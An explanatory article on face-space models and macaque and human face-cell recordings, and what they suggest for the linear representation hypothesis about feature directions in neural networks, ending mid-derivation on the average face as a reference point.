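# What face perception research suggests about feature geometry in neural networks

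## Faces as points and features as directions

Face perception is the ability to tell faces apart and to judge age, sex, mood and other properties from them. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have often described it with a geometric model called face space, in which each face is a point and the distance between two points represents how different the faces look. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained neural networks compute internally, use a similar model. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers treat that list as a point in a space and look for directions in the space that correspond to properties of the input, such as the language of a text or the age of a face. Whether we can learn anything about networks from decades of measurements on faces depends on how similar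 the two spaces are.

### Vectors, projections and angles

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. Brain recordings also give activation vectors. If a neuroscientist records 100 neurons while a monkey looks at a photograph, the 100 firing rates form a 100-dimensional vector. An attribute is a property that varies between inputs. For faces, the usual attributes are age, sex, pose and expression. An attribute direction is the vector along which the representation moves when one attribute changes and the rest stay fixed.

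The best-known example concerns words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the idea's popularity to a 2013 discovery that, in some language models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Adding one fixed vector to the vector for a male word therefore gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart.

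The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The dot product of a vector with a direction of length 1 is the vector's projection on that direction, or how far the vector extends along it. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point opposite ways. Vectors at right angles are called orthogonal, and moving any distance along one of them doesn't change the projection on the other.

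### Building a face space

The psychologist Tim Valentine published the face-space model in 1991 to explain several awkward findings together. Valentine, Lewis and Hills (2014) recount the main ones in *Face-space*. People recognise distinctive famous faces faster than typical ones, but they take longer to tell distinctive faces from jumbled faces. Both results follow if faces cluster around a centre. A typical face has many near neighbours, which make it easier to classify as a face but harder to identify, while a distinctive face is further out and has few.

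Valentine did not specify the dimensions. Head height, the distance between the eyes, age and masculinity were all candidates. Anyone who wants to generate faces from the model has to choose, and the common choice is principal component analysis (PCA). This method takes a cloud of data points and finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Each of these directions is a component. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* has a typical recipe for faces, modelled on an earlier experiment with macaques:

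1. Take 200 frontal photographs and mark the same 95 landmarks on each, such as the corners of the eyes.
2. Average the landmark positions to get the mean shape, run PCA on the positions, and keep the first 25 components. These are the shape dimensions.
3. Warp every photograph so that its landmarks fall on the mean positions. The remaining differences lie in colouring and texture.
4. Run PCA on the warped photographs and keep 25 components again. These are the appearance dimensions.

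Fifty numbers now describe a face. Alabort-i-Medina and Zafeiriou (2016), in *A Unified Framework for Compositional Fitting of Active Appearance Models*, write the general model as two sums:

shape = mean shape + p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

texture = mean texture + c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …

The s and a terms are the components, and the p and c terms are the weights that differ from face to face. Choosing the weights, building the texture, and warping it into the shape produces a new face. The average face is at the origin, where every weight is zero, because the method subtracts the mean. That placement alone is not evidence that a brain also puts the average face at the origin.

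Methods vary between laboratories. Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston (2023), in *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, joined shape and texture into one long vector per face, then ran one PCA on 50 male faces and another on 50 female faces. Other groups start from three-dimensional scans.

### Caricatures, anti-faces and the choice of origin

In such a space the direction from the average stands for identity, and the length of the vector stands for distinctiveness. Experimenters can therefore keep the identity and vary its strength. Dakin and Omigie (2009), in *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity*, used this rule, here slightly rearranged, on 32 key-points per face:

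new face = average + (W/100) × (original − average)

W is the identity strength. At 0% the rule gives the average face, and at 100% it gives the original. Above 100% it gives a caricature, which exaggerates whatever sets the person apart. At −100% it gives the anti-face, which differs from the average by the same amount as the original but in the opposite direction. For example, someone with a long nose and wide-set eyes has an anti-face with a short nose and close-set eyes.

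Take a toy space with two measurements, eye distance and nose length, and suppose that the average face has 60 mm and 50 mm.

| Face | W | Eye distance, nose length (mm) | Deviation from average | Length | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0% | 60, 50 | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |
| Original | 100% | 63, 54 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| Caricature | 150% | 64.5, 56 | (4.5, 6) | 7.5 | 1 |
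| Anti-face | −100% | 57, 46 | (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 |

A second person with measurements of 64 and 47 deviates by (4, −3). That vector also has length 5, so this face is as distinctive as the original, but the cosine between the two deviation vectors is 0.

All these cosines depend on measuring from the average face. The original and its anti-face would have a cosine above 0.999 if we measured from zero instead, because both vectors would then consist mostly of what all faces share. Zero here is a face with no nose and no gap between its eyes. Cosines between activation vectors can mislead in the same way whenever the vectors' mean over many inputs is far from zero.

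Two-dimensional pictures also mislead about where faces lie. If faces follow a normal distribution on each of d dimensions, most lie about √d standard deviations from the centre. With 50 dimensions that is about 7, and nearly all faces fall between 5.5 and 8.5. (For 1,000 dimensions the figure is about 32, not the 1,000 that Valentine and colleagues give.) The centre is still the densest spot, but very few faces are close to average on every dimension. This fits the ratings that Valentine and colleagues review, in which people judge most faces moderately typical and very few highly typical.

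Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, tested whether distance in a PCA space matches the differences people see between faces. They generated 232 pairs of faces from a model built on scans of 200 adults, covering all combinations of eight vector lengths and eight angles. They then had 26 people arrange the pairs on a touchscreen by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Straight-line distance predicted the judgments well (a goodness of fit of 0.82), and an S-shaped function of that distance did slightly better (0.86), since people distinguished little among very close pairs or among very distant ones. Distance was also slightly better than angle at predicting which pairs people took for the same person.

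Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Mapping the representational geometry of subjective face identity discrimination*, found a larger role for angle. They used the internal space of an image-generating network instead of a PCA space, and angle alone captured 76% of the explainable variance in 40 participants' judgments of whether faces showed the same person. The size of the change needed to make a face look like a different person depended on the starting face and the direction of the change. So "direction is identity" is a fair approximation for human judgments, although steps of equal size in this space do not always look equally large.

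### With a norm or without one

Valentine's 1991 paper contained two versions of the model. In the norm-based version, people encode a face by the direction and length of its deviation from the average face. In the exemplar-based version, they encode it by its similarity to stored faces, and the average has no special role. Distinctive faces are easy to recognise in the exemplar-based version too, because few stored faces lie near them.

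The norm-based and exemplar-based versions of face space differ on what makes two faces similar. In the exemplar version, Valentine proposed that similarity depends only on the distance between two faces, which implies that equal distances should look like equal differences anywhere in the space and in any direction. A 2010 experiment by Ross, Hancock and Lewis counts against this, because people had more trouble detecting a change along the line through the average face than an equal physical change at an angle to that line.

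Valentine said only that similarity in the norm-based version depended on the vectors. The dot product is an obvious candidate, but if one face deviates from the norm by (3, 4) and another by (4, 3), caricaturing the second face to (6, 4.5) raises their dot product from 24 to 36. This wrongly implies that exaggerating one face made it more like the other. Byatt and Rhodes suggested in 1998 dividing the cosine of the angle between the vectors by the distance between the faces, and on that measure the similarity drops from 0.68 to 0.32. In 2014, Valentine and colleagues regarded the role of the norm as an open question because they found no consensus on the right measure.

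Better recognition of caricatures is only weak evidence for the norm-based version. That version does predict it, since a longer vector in the same direction ought to be a stronger signal of the same person. But Lewis also got better recognition for caricatures in a computer simulation of the exemplar-based version, because exaggeration moves a face away from its competitors faster than it weakens the match with its own stored copy. (The same simulation suggested that people use between 15 and 22 dimensions.) The effect itself is also in some doubt, because several later studies with good-quality images found no advantage for caricatures, or even an advantage for faces moved towards the average.

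### The linear representation hypothesis

The corresponding claim about neural networks, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that they represent features as directions in activation space. In this literature, a feature is any concept or relation in the input that a researcher tries to measure or manipulate, including an attribute of a face. A 2022 paper on toy networks by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic popularized the term "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

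Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two readings of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The strong reading is that networks represent all the features they use this way, and the weak reading is that they represent some of them this way. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak reading well supported and the strong reading speculative, and pointed out that many successful examples do little to support the strong reading. A single good counterexample is enough to refute it, and researchers have found several, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

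The weak form has the opposite problem. It is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be treated as one that the word "some" didn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. These details can affect the result. For example, one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies (king is to queen as man is to what?) on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

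They also stress the difference between information a network contains and information it uses, which applies equally to brains. A researcher may be able to read an attribute out of an activation vector with a weighted sum of its numbers, a method called linear probing. This shows that the vector contains the information, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, which means changing the vector and checking whether the output changes to match. Similarly, a weighted sum of firing rates might predict a face's age very well even if nothing downstream in the monkey's brain ever computes that sum.

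### Orthogonality and the meanings of "independent"

The axes of a PCA face space are orthogonal because PCA requires each new component to be at right angles to the earlier ones. It returns orthogonal components even for house prices or random noise, so the orthogonality is not evidence about faces or the systems that process them. Valentine (2000), in *Face-Space Models of Face Recognition*, called a space like this an image space rather than a psychological one, and doubted that pixel values were a plausible starting point for a theory of the mind. Showing that a brain or a network represents two attributes in orthogonal directions requires measuring those directions in the neurons or in the layer itself.

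The components don't align with attributes either. Ageing alters skin, jaw and hairline together, so the age direction is a mixture of many components. The sex direction is another mixture, and the angle between the two could be anything. The angle also depends on the units used for each component. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but rescaling the first axis by a factor of two turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Such rescaling is routine; Elson and colleagues, for example, measured each component in standard deviations.

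The word "independent" causes much confusion because it can mean three different things. Two attributes can be uncorrelated in the data, meaning that one does not tend to rise or fall with the other across a set of faces. This depends only on the sample. If the men in a collection of photographs happen to be older than the women, age and sex are correlated however a brain or network represents them. Two attributes can also be orthogonal in the representation, meaning that the cosine of the angle between their directions is zero. Finally, they can be separately changeable by intervention, meaning that changing the activation vector can alter how the system treats one attribute without altering how it treats the other. PCA produces components that are both uncorrelated in the sample and orthogonal in the space, which may be why people confuse these two properties, but it does not show whether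 attributes can be changed separately by intervention.

Orthogonal directions are neither sufficient nor necessary for changing one feature without changing another. If a layer has two units, with age along (1, 0) and sex along (0, 1), and a later layer computes sex as half the first unit plus the second, then one step along the age direction changes the computed value for sex by 0.5. If age instead runs along (1, 0) and sex along (1, 1), the directions have a cosine of 0.71. But if the later layer computes age as the first unit minus the second, and sex as the second unit, a step along either direction changes that feature's value by 1 and leaves the other unchanged.

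Human vision shows a similar gap between how facial attributes are coded and how people use them. *Visual adaptation and face perception* (Webster and MacLeod, 2011) notes that people can readily judge a face's age or sex whatever its other attributes. Yet adaptation aftereffects, the changes in how a face looks after someone has viewed a different face for a long time, often depend on combinations of attributes, suggesting that the visual system may not code them entirely independently.

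### How orthogonal is orthogonal by chance?

Measured cosines are almost never exactly zero, so a reported value means little without a baseline. One baseline is the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the unit vector along the second. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and since no coordinate is special, each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d.

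| Dimensions | Standard deviation of a random cosine | A cosine of 0.1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (a typical PCA face space) | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 512 (a common size in face-recognition networks) | 0.044 | 2.3 |
| 4,096 (a layer of a mid-sized language model) | 0.016 | 6.4 |

A cosine of 0.1 between the directions for age and sex is thus unremarkable in 50 dimensions, but in 4,096 it clearly indicates that the two are partly aligned. A cosine of 0.01 in a language model is typical of two arbitrary directions, so it is not evidence of unusual separation. Lee and colleagues report that other researchers found random concepts to be nearly orthogonal, which somewhat weakened an influential claim that language models keep unrelated concepts orthogonal.

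The formula assumes that directions spread evenly over all dimensions. Real activation vectors often vary mostly along a few, which makes chance cosines larger than the formula's 1/√d. A safer baseline is the range of cosines obtained by repeatedly shuffling the attribute labels among the inputs and recomputing the directions.

### What there is to compare

Very little research compares face coding with language models, and the closest work is on vision. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) found neurons in macaques whose firing rate tracks a face's position along a single axis of face space. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) compares those axes with "concept axes" in DINO, an image network that learns without labels, where opposite ends of an axis stand for opposite meanings. Most steps from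 face cells to language models are still inferences, and each property has to be checked separately.

Direction is the most basic of these properties. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) describes a face cell's response r with the formula r = c·f + c₀, which projects the face's coordinates f onto the cell's preferred axis c and adds a constant. A linear probe on a network layer has the same form. But a researcher fits the probe from outside, whereas the formula describes what a single cell does, so the shared form doesn't show whether the network computes such a projection. For the reference point, the question is whether the average input has a special status in the system or only in the experimenter's PCA. Researchers also have to measure orthogonality in the system and compare it with the chance baseline.

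The two cases seem quite different in capacity. A face space needs only about 50 dimensions, and a brain has far more neurons than that to represent them. A language model may have to fit many more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this is possible in principle. If only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer can store and still read out linearly grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Their construction uses directions that are only approximately orthogonal.

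The last property is constancy, which means that a direction keeps its meaning over time and across inputs. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) compared neurons' preferred axes 80–100 milliseconds into the response to an image with those at 120–140 milliseconds. For objects, the early and late axes were clearly correlated. For faces, the correlations tended to be negative, so decoding the late response with a direction estimated from the early one would give wrong readings. Steering, which changes a model's output by adding an attribute direction to its activation vector, relies on that direction having much the same meaning wherever it is added.

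## Face cells that measure position along an axis

Macaques have several small regions in the temporal lobe, called face patches, that respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Researchers locate the patches with a brain scanner and then record from single neurons inside them. These recordings are the main evidence that a brain represents faces by their positions along axes.

### Ramp-shaped responses to cartoons

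Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, recorded from cells in the middle face patch of three macaques. On average, the cells responded 83% as strongly to cartoon faces as to photographs of faces, compared with 17% for other objects. Cartoons are also much easier to control. The researchers drew each cartoon using 19 parameters, including the distance between the eyes, the size of the irises and the ratio of the face's height to its width. Each parameter had 11 possible values, and all 19 changed at random every 117 milliseconds, so the researchers could work out how a cell's firing depended on each parameter separately.

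Of the 272 cells in this experiment, 90% responded to at least one parameter, and those cells responded to 2.8 parameters on average. Most of the response curves (62%) peaked at one end of the range, and two thirds of those had their minimum at the other end. The curves in this last group were close to straight lines on average, so the firing rate gives the value of the parameter. A cell that stored a picture of one particular face should instead fire most at that face's eye distance and less at smaller or larger distances. The extremes that drew the strongest responses were often outside the range of real faces, with eyes that almost merged or that touched the edge of the head.

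The effects of different parameters were also nearly additive. Summing a cell's separate curves for two parameters predicted its response to combinations of them with an average correlation of 0.88, although multiplying the curves did slightly better (0.89). But removing the rest of the face abolished the response to a parameter in 29% of the cells tested, and in the others the response was on average 2.2 times as strong when the whole face was present. A simple sum doesn't account for this dependence on the rest of the face, so it can describe these cells only when the face is complete.

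A steady rise in a cell's firing along one parameter is consistent with many possible codes. For example, firing could rise steadily with eye distance and still peak at one particular skin tone. To show that a cell measures position along a single axis, researchers also have to show that its response doesn't change in directions perpendicular to that axis.

### The axis model

Chang and Tsao ran that test with realistic faces. They drew 2,000 faces at random from a space of 50 shape and appearance dimensions, built as described earlier. They showed each face three to five times to two macaques while recording from 205 face-selective cells, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in the anterior medial patch (AM). Earlier work suggested that AM was the last stage of face processing in this part of the brain.

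They modelled each cell with the projection formula given earlier, r = c·f + c₀, with f now holding 50 coordinates. They estimated the preferred axis c by averaging all the faces, weighting each face by the number of spikes it produced. Because the faces are centred on the average face, the c₀ term averages to zero over many faces, leaving each coordinate of c multiplied by how much the faces vary on that dimension. If the faces vary equally on all dimensions, the weighted average points along c. For normally distributed faces, it does so even if the ramp is curved.

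Cells in both areas had ramp-shaped responses along the axes estimated this way. The average cell responded significantly to about 6 of the 50 dimensions. Cells in the middle patches responded mostly to shape, and cells in AM responded mostly to appearance.

Chang and Tsao tested how AM cells respond along directions orthogonal to each cell's preferred axis. They used only the appearance dimensions, because these cells respond weakly to shape, and including the shape dimensions could have made the responses look flat for that reason alone. They averaged each cell's response curves along 300 orthogonal directions, and the result was nearly flat. They also simulated exemplar cells, which fire most for one stored face and less for faces further from it, with the same noise as the real cells. The simulated cells had a clear peak along the orthogonal directions.

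The exemplar model becomes almost the same as the axis model if the stored face is far enough away, because faces equally distant from it then lie on an almost flat surface. Chang and Tsao therefore limited the stored face to twice the average distance of real faces from the centre when they fitted both models to the recordings. They passed each model's output through a flexible curve, so neither had to predict a linear response. On 100 faces not used in the fitting, the axis model explained 57% of the variance in firing and the exemplar model 42%. No model could explain more than about 71%, because a cell's response to the same face varies from one showing to the next, so the axis model explained about four fifths of the variance that any model could.

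The cells are close to linear in the 50 shape and appearance dimensions, but when Chang and Tsao replaced these with the first 50 principal components of the raw pixels, the axis model explained only 30% of the variance. Any claim that a brain or a network represents a feature linearly therefore has to specify how the feature is measured.

### Different faces, same response

The axis model predicts that very different faces can produce exactly the same response in a cell. For example, a toy face space might have three dimensions (face width, eye height and skin tone), each measured from the average face. A cell in this example has the preferred axis (2, 1, 2) and fires 10 spikes per second for the average face.

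| Face | Width, eye height, skin tone | Projection term c·f | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| A | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 14 |
| B | (−1, 2, 2) | −2 + 2 + 4 = 4 | 14 |
| C | (3, 0.5, 1) | 6 + 0.5 + 2 = 8.5 | 18.5 |

Face A is wide and otherwise average, while face B is narrow, with high eyes and a different skin tone. The difference between them, (−3, 2, 2), has a dot product of zero with the cell's axis, so nobody could tell from this cell's firing which of the two faces the monkey saw. Face C is much closer to A (a distance of 1.5, against 4.1 between A and B), but the step from A to C runs along the preferred axis and raises the firing rate by 4.5. A second cell with the axis (1, 2, 0) would distinguish A from B, since their projections onto that axis are 2 and 3.

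Chang and Tsao built such faces for real cells. While recording from a cell, they measured its preferred axis, generated a grid of 144 faces that varied along this axis and one orthogonal axis, and showed them to the monkey. In the 22 cells tested, firing varied on average only 8.5% as much along the orthogonal axis as along the preferred one, so the response along the orthogonal axis was approximately flat.

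This result changes how we should interpret some well-known AM cells that respond to only a few of the faces in a test set and had looked like detectors for particular individuals. Chang and Tsao found that such a cell's response curves sharply along its axis, so only faces near one end make it fire. Its response is nearly flat along the orthogonal axis, like that of other AM cells, which explains why the few faces that excite it may not look alike.

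### Reading faces from a population

One projection gives little information about a face, but 205 different projections are enough to locate it in a 50-dimensional space. For a whole population, the formula becomes R = SF + C, where R is the list of the cells' responses, F is the face's coordinates, C is the constants, and each row of the table S is one cell's preferred axis. Chang and Tsao used linear regression on 1,999 of the 2,000 faces to fit the reverse mapping, from responses to coordinates, and then predicted the coordinates of the remaining face. The faces they rebuilt this way closely resembled the ones the monkeys had seen. The method picked the right face from 40 candidates about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

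*Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* describes the same inversion with six dimensions and uses it to model how well a monkey's face cells identify a face when a second face is next to it.

Chang and Tsao also recorded the responses of 46 AM cells to faces seen from the front and in profile. The preferred axes estimated from the two sets of faces were highly correlated on the appearance dimensions, and one set of weights per cell was enough to decode both sets. This is good evidence that a direction can keep its meaning across different inputs, although the axes of face cells can also change during a single response.

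Good linear decoding does not show that individual cells follow the axis model. Chang and Tsao simulated 2,000 exemplar cells and ran PCA on their responses. The leading components, which are weighted sums of the responses, were almost perfectly linear in the face coordinates even though no single cell was. Similarly, a linear probe that reads age accurately from a layer of a neural network does not show how the individual units behave. The evidence for axis-like cells comes from the flat responses and the comparison of models, not from the rebuilt faces.

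### Preferred axes and attribute directions

A cell's preferred axis is easy to confuse with an attribute direction in the brain, but they belong to different spaces. The preferred axis is a direction in face space, with one number for each of the 50 dimensions. An attribute direction in the brain is a direction in the space of population responses, with one number for each cell. Suppose that two cells change their firing with age and sex as follows:

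| Change in the face | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step in age | +2 | +2 |
| One step in sex | +1 | −1 |

Each column is a preferred axis and each row is an attribute direction. The preferred axes, (2, 1) and (2, −1), overlap with a cosine of 0.6, while the attribute directions, (2, 2) and (1, −1), are orthogonal. Each cell responds to both age and sex, but the sum of the two responses depends only on age and the difference only on sex.

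Orthogonal preferred axes can also give attribute directions that aren't orthogonal. For example, two cells with preferred axes (1, 1) and (2, −2) give the attribute directions (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine of −0.6. We therefore can't infer the angles between attribute directions from the angles between cells' preferred axes.

In Chang and Tsao's result, orthogonality means that a cell's response doesn't change when a face varies at right angles to that cell's axis. It doesn't mean that different cells' axes are orthogonal to each other. At most 50 axes can be mutually orthogonal in a 50-dimensional space, so some of the 205 cells' axes must overlap. This overlap doesn't impair the linear code. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* points out that cells with different preferred axes together represent the whole face space as a flat subspace of their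 possible responses.

This is close to how interpretability researchers usually describe a network layer, where each feature has a direction spread over many units and each unit contributes to many features. But in the macaque experiments, the experimenters chose the space in which they measured the cells' preferred axes. To get the direction for age, researchers would first have to find the mixture of the 50 dimensions that corresponds to ageing, then calculate how each cell responds to it.

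### Do single cells have single meanings?

A linear code can use oblique axes, but individual brain cells could still align with properties that people recognise. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used a β-VAE to look for such alignment in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. This kind of network learns without labels to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them, while a penalty weighted by β pushes the numbers to vary independently. After training on about 2,100 photographs of faces, the units holding these numbers corresponded to properties such as age, hairstyle and smiling.

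The researchers compared these units with recordings of 159 AM cells from macaques that had seen the same photographs. Their alignment score is high when a single unit accounts for most of the prediction of a cell's responses. The β-VAE scored higher than every other model they tried, including the shape-and-appearance model, and about as high as equally small groups of real cells did when compared with the full set of cells. Across 400 versions of the network, those that separated the factors in the faces more cleanly also matched the cells better (a correlation of 0.96). From only 12 cells, each paired with one unit, the researchers could rebuild recognisable versions of faces that were not in the network's training data.

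The units' labels are less certain than their match to face cells. When 300 people chose from 17 options to describe how a unit changed a face, an average of 32% agreed on the most popular label. That is well above the 12% expected by chance, but agreement ranged from 11% to 71% depending on the unit. The network also learned only a dozen or so factors, too few to describe a face fully. Only about a tenth of the cells had a single unit that accounted for more than half of the variance explained by all 50 shape and appearance dimensions.

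Higgins and colleagues also tested whether the match depended on the real cells. They replaced each cell with a random mixture of all 159, and the alignment scores fell sharply. This suggests that the original cells are special, but the fall might partly reflect a loss of variety. The mixtures used only positive weights, which makes them resemble each other. Even if the real cells were uncorrelated, two such mixtures would have a correlation of about 0.64.

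Rotating the axes is a fairer control, because it mixes the cells' responses without changing any distance or angle between the activation vectors. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that the axes defined by individual units agree across people, across networks with different designs, and between brains and networks. If the code were purely geometric, so that only the arrangement of points mattered, there would be no reason for these axes to agree.

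De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues applied the method to 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026). They matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another, measured the correlation on new sentences, then rotated the first model's axes and repeated the matching. Rotation lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it did so in every pair of models. When they matched the models to brain scans of people reading sentences, rotation caused larger relative drops (17% and 27% in two experiments), though from correlations of only about 0.07. The best possible rotation still gave a better match than the original axes.

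Individual units in both macaques and language models therefore seem to carry some meaning of their own, but far less than they would if each unit encoded a single property. This is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, which doesn't specify whether any feature's direction coincides with a single unit.

### Objections to the axis code

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, argued that Chang and Tsao had not found the code for recognising faces. They said that researchers had described faces as patterns across many neurons since the 1980s, and that nobody in the field seriously believed in one neuron per face. This objection affects the novelty of the result more than its truth, and the flat responses along orthogonal directions were still new evidence.

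Rossion and Taubert also complained that the study had no null hypothesis. They asked whether, with 50 dimensions to fit, face cells would have given equally good results for a space built from round fruits. Chang and Tsao had partly guarded against this by testing their models on faces left out of the fitting and by comparing them with a pixel-based model, which did much worse with the same number of dimensions. But they did not test a space built from fruit. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* later came closer to that test. It reports that face cells' preferred axes can also be estimated from non-face objects, but that these axes are uncorrelated with those estimated from faces.

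Another possible bias is that Chang and Tsao generated their test faces from the same 50 dimensions that the model used. Chang and other colleagues later tested how well several face models predicted responses to real photographs, using recordings that Higgins and colleagues reused. According to Higgins and colleagues, deep networks trained to classify images did not explain single cells better than the shape-and-appearance model. A β-VAE could match that model when both had few dimensions, but the full set of shape and appearance dimensions explained more. The shape-and-appearance model's fit therefore does not depend on artificial faces. However, the comparison also shows that several different sets of coordinates can predict the same cells fairly well, so it is risky to treat any one of them as the brain's own.

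Rossion and Taubert also question what the cells are for. Monkeys need hundreds of training trials to tell individual monkey faces apart in the laboratory, and several studies found that turning faces upside down does not hurt their performance, although it hurts people's. Removing the part of the temporal lobe that contains most of their face cells only slightly affects how well they recognize individuals, but it severely impairs their ability to judge where someone is looking. Rossion and Taubert compared decoding faces from these cells to decoding spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex, which could succeed without telling us how people understand language.

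The middle-patch cells do show some effect of inversion. Freiwald and colleagues counted 25% fewer significant response curves for upside-down cartoons. But this does not address the behavioural evidence, because the recordings show how the cells respond to faces, not whether the monkey uses those responses to recognise anyone. Researchers would have to intervene on the cells' activity to test that.

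### Whole faces or parts

Most of the 50 dimensions change several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for example, alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) asked whether the cells respond to single parts instead. They cut photographs of ten macaques into eyes, mouth, outer face and body, and recombined the pieces into realistic images of new monkeys. They recorded from 208 face-selective cells in AM and a neighbouring patch, following the same cells for one to two weeks.

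Most cells responded mainly to one part of the face. One AM cell fired for the eyes of one particular monkey, regardless of the mouth, head, body or background shown with them. Among the 48 cells classed as eye-selective, the eyes explained 18% of the variance in firing on average, the mouth 2%, and the combination of eyes and mouth another 2%. Cells selective for the mouth or the outer face showed a similar pattern.

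This conflicts with only part of the axis code. In the formula r = c·f + c₀, each feature adds its own contribution, so combining features should have no extra effect. Waidmann and colleagues found very little. A cell that responds only to the eyes could have an axis with zero weight on everything else. Because the 50 PCA dimensions mix facial parts, that cell would appear to respond to several dimensions, as the average cell did in Chang and Tsao's experiment.

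The shape of the response is a more serious problem for the axis code. Some cells fired for the eyes of only one or two monkeys out of ten. Their response might rise steeply along an axis or peak at one kind of eye, and ten sets of eyes are too few to tell which. An experiment that varied the eyes continuously in several directions could settle the question.

The choice of model can also cause a study to miss local features. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* describes a network related to the β-VAE whose learned dimensions did not capture fine details such as the relative position and size of the eyes or nose. If a network lacks a dimension for eye size, comparing its units with brain cells cannot show that any cell responds to eye size.

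### Recordings from people

Researchers can look for axis coding in humans by recording from people with severe epilepsy who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 such patients 500 photographs of objects from 50 categories. They described each photograph by its features in a neural network trained on images, then tested whether the signal at each electrode rose or fell along a direction in that feature space. It did so at 41% of the visually responsive sites in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right. Rossion and Taubert consider this region, on the underside of the temporal lobe, critical for recognising faces in humans.

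The electrodes recorded the combined activity of many neurons, and most of the pictures were not of faces. Combined activity is a weak test of what single cells do, since Chang and Tsao's simulation showed that sums of exemplar cells can look like axis cells. The recordings support a linear code for objects in local populations of human neurons, but they do not show whether single human neurons have flat responses along directions orthogonal to their axis, as macaque neurons do.

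The same patients' brains showed little axis coding deeper in the temporal lobe. The researchers recorded single neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory, and found what they call region-based coding. A neuron fired for objects that fell within a limited part of an object space, which the researchers built using the directions from the visual areas.

An earlier study also found region-based coding for faces. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, showed patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons they analysed, 155 responded selectively to certain people, and 102 of these responded to more than one person. For 42 of the 102, all the people who excited the neuron were close together in a space of facial features taken from a face-recognition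 network. These people looked alike, for example in skin tone or eye shape, and did not have to be connected in any other way. The regions these neurons responded to also predicted their responses to new faces.

Moving a face far enough in any direction takes it out of a region, which is not true of an axis. The neuron's response rises as a face enters the region and falls as it leaves, so it cannot simply increase or decrease steadily along an axis. The researchers mapped the regions in a two-dimensional summary of the network's features, which can distort distances, but they got the same result using all the dimensions.

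Region-based neurons and axis cells could be successive stages of one system. Chang and Tsao noted that a cell that responds to one specific face is easy to build by combining the responses of axis cells, then applying a function that boosts the strongest combined response and suppresses the rest. Cao, Zhang and colleagues found signs of communication between the human visual areas and deeper brain areas, which fits this idea but doesn't show that region-based neurons compute their responses this way. If they do, a linear code for visual features feeds a nonlinear code for groups of similar faces, and a researcher looking for directions would find them at the first stage but miss much of what single neurons do at the second.

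## The average face as a reference point

Norm-based coding describes every face by how it differs from the average face, whereas the axis formula from the macaque recordings gives the average no special role. The distinction matters for the claim that networks represent features as directions, because a direction is enough to compare two inputs on a feature, but giving either one a value requires choosing a zero point.

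### What an origin adds to a direction

Suppose that age runs along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a layer with two neurons, and that a face produces the activation vector (8, 6). Its projection on the age direction is 9.6. If the average face produces (5, 5), with a projection of 7, the face is 2.6 units older than average. If the average face produces (8, 8), with a projection of 11.2, the same face is 1.6 units younger than average. The choice of average face does not change the difference in age between any two faces.

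A perfectly linear cell can't reveal which reference the brain uses. If such a cell measures a face f from a reference face m along its preferred axis c, and fires at rate b for the reference face, its response is

c·(f − m) + b = c·f + (b − c·m)

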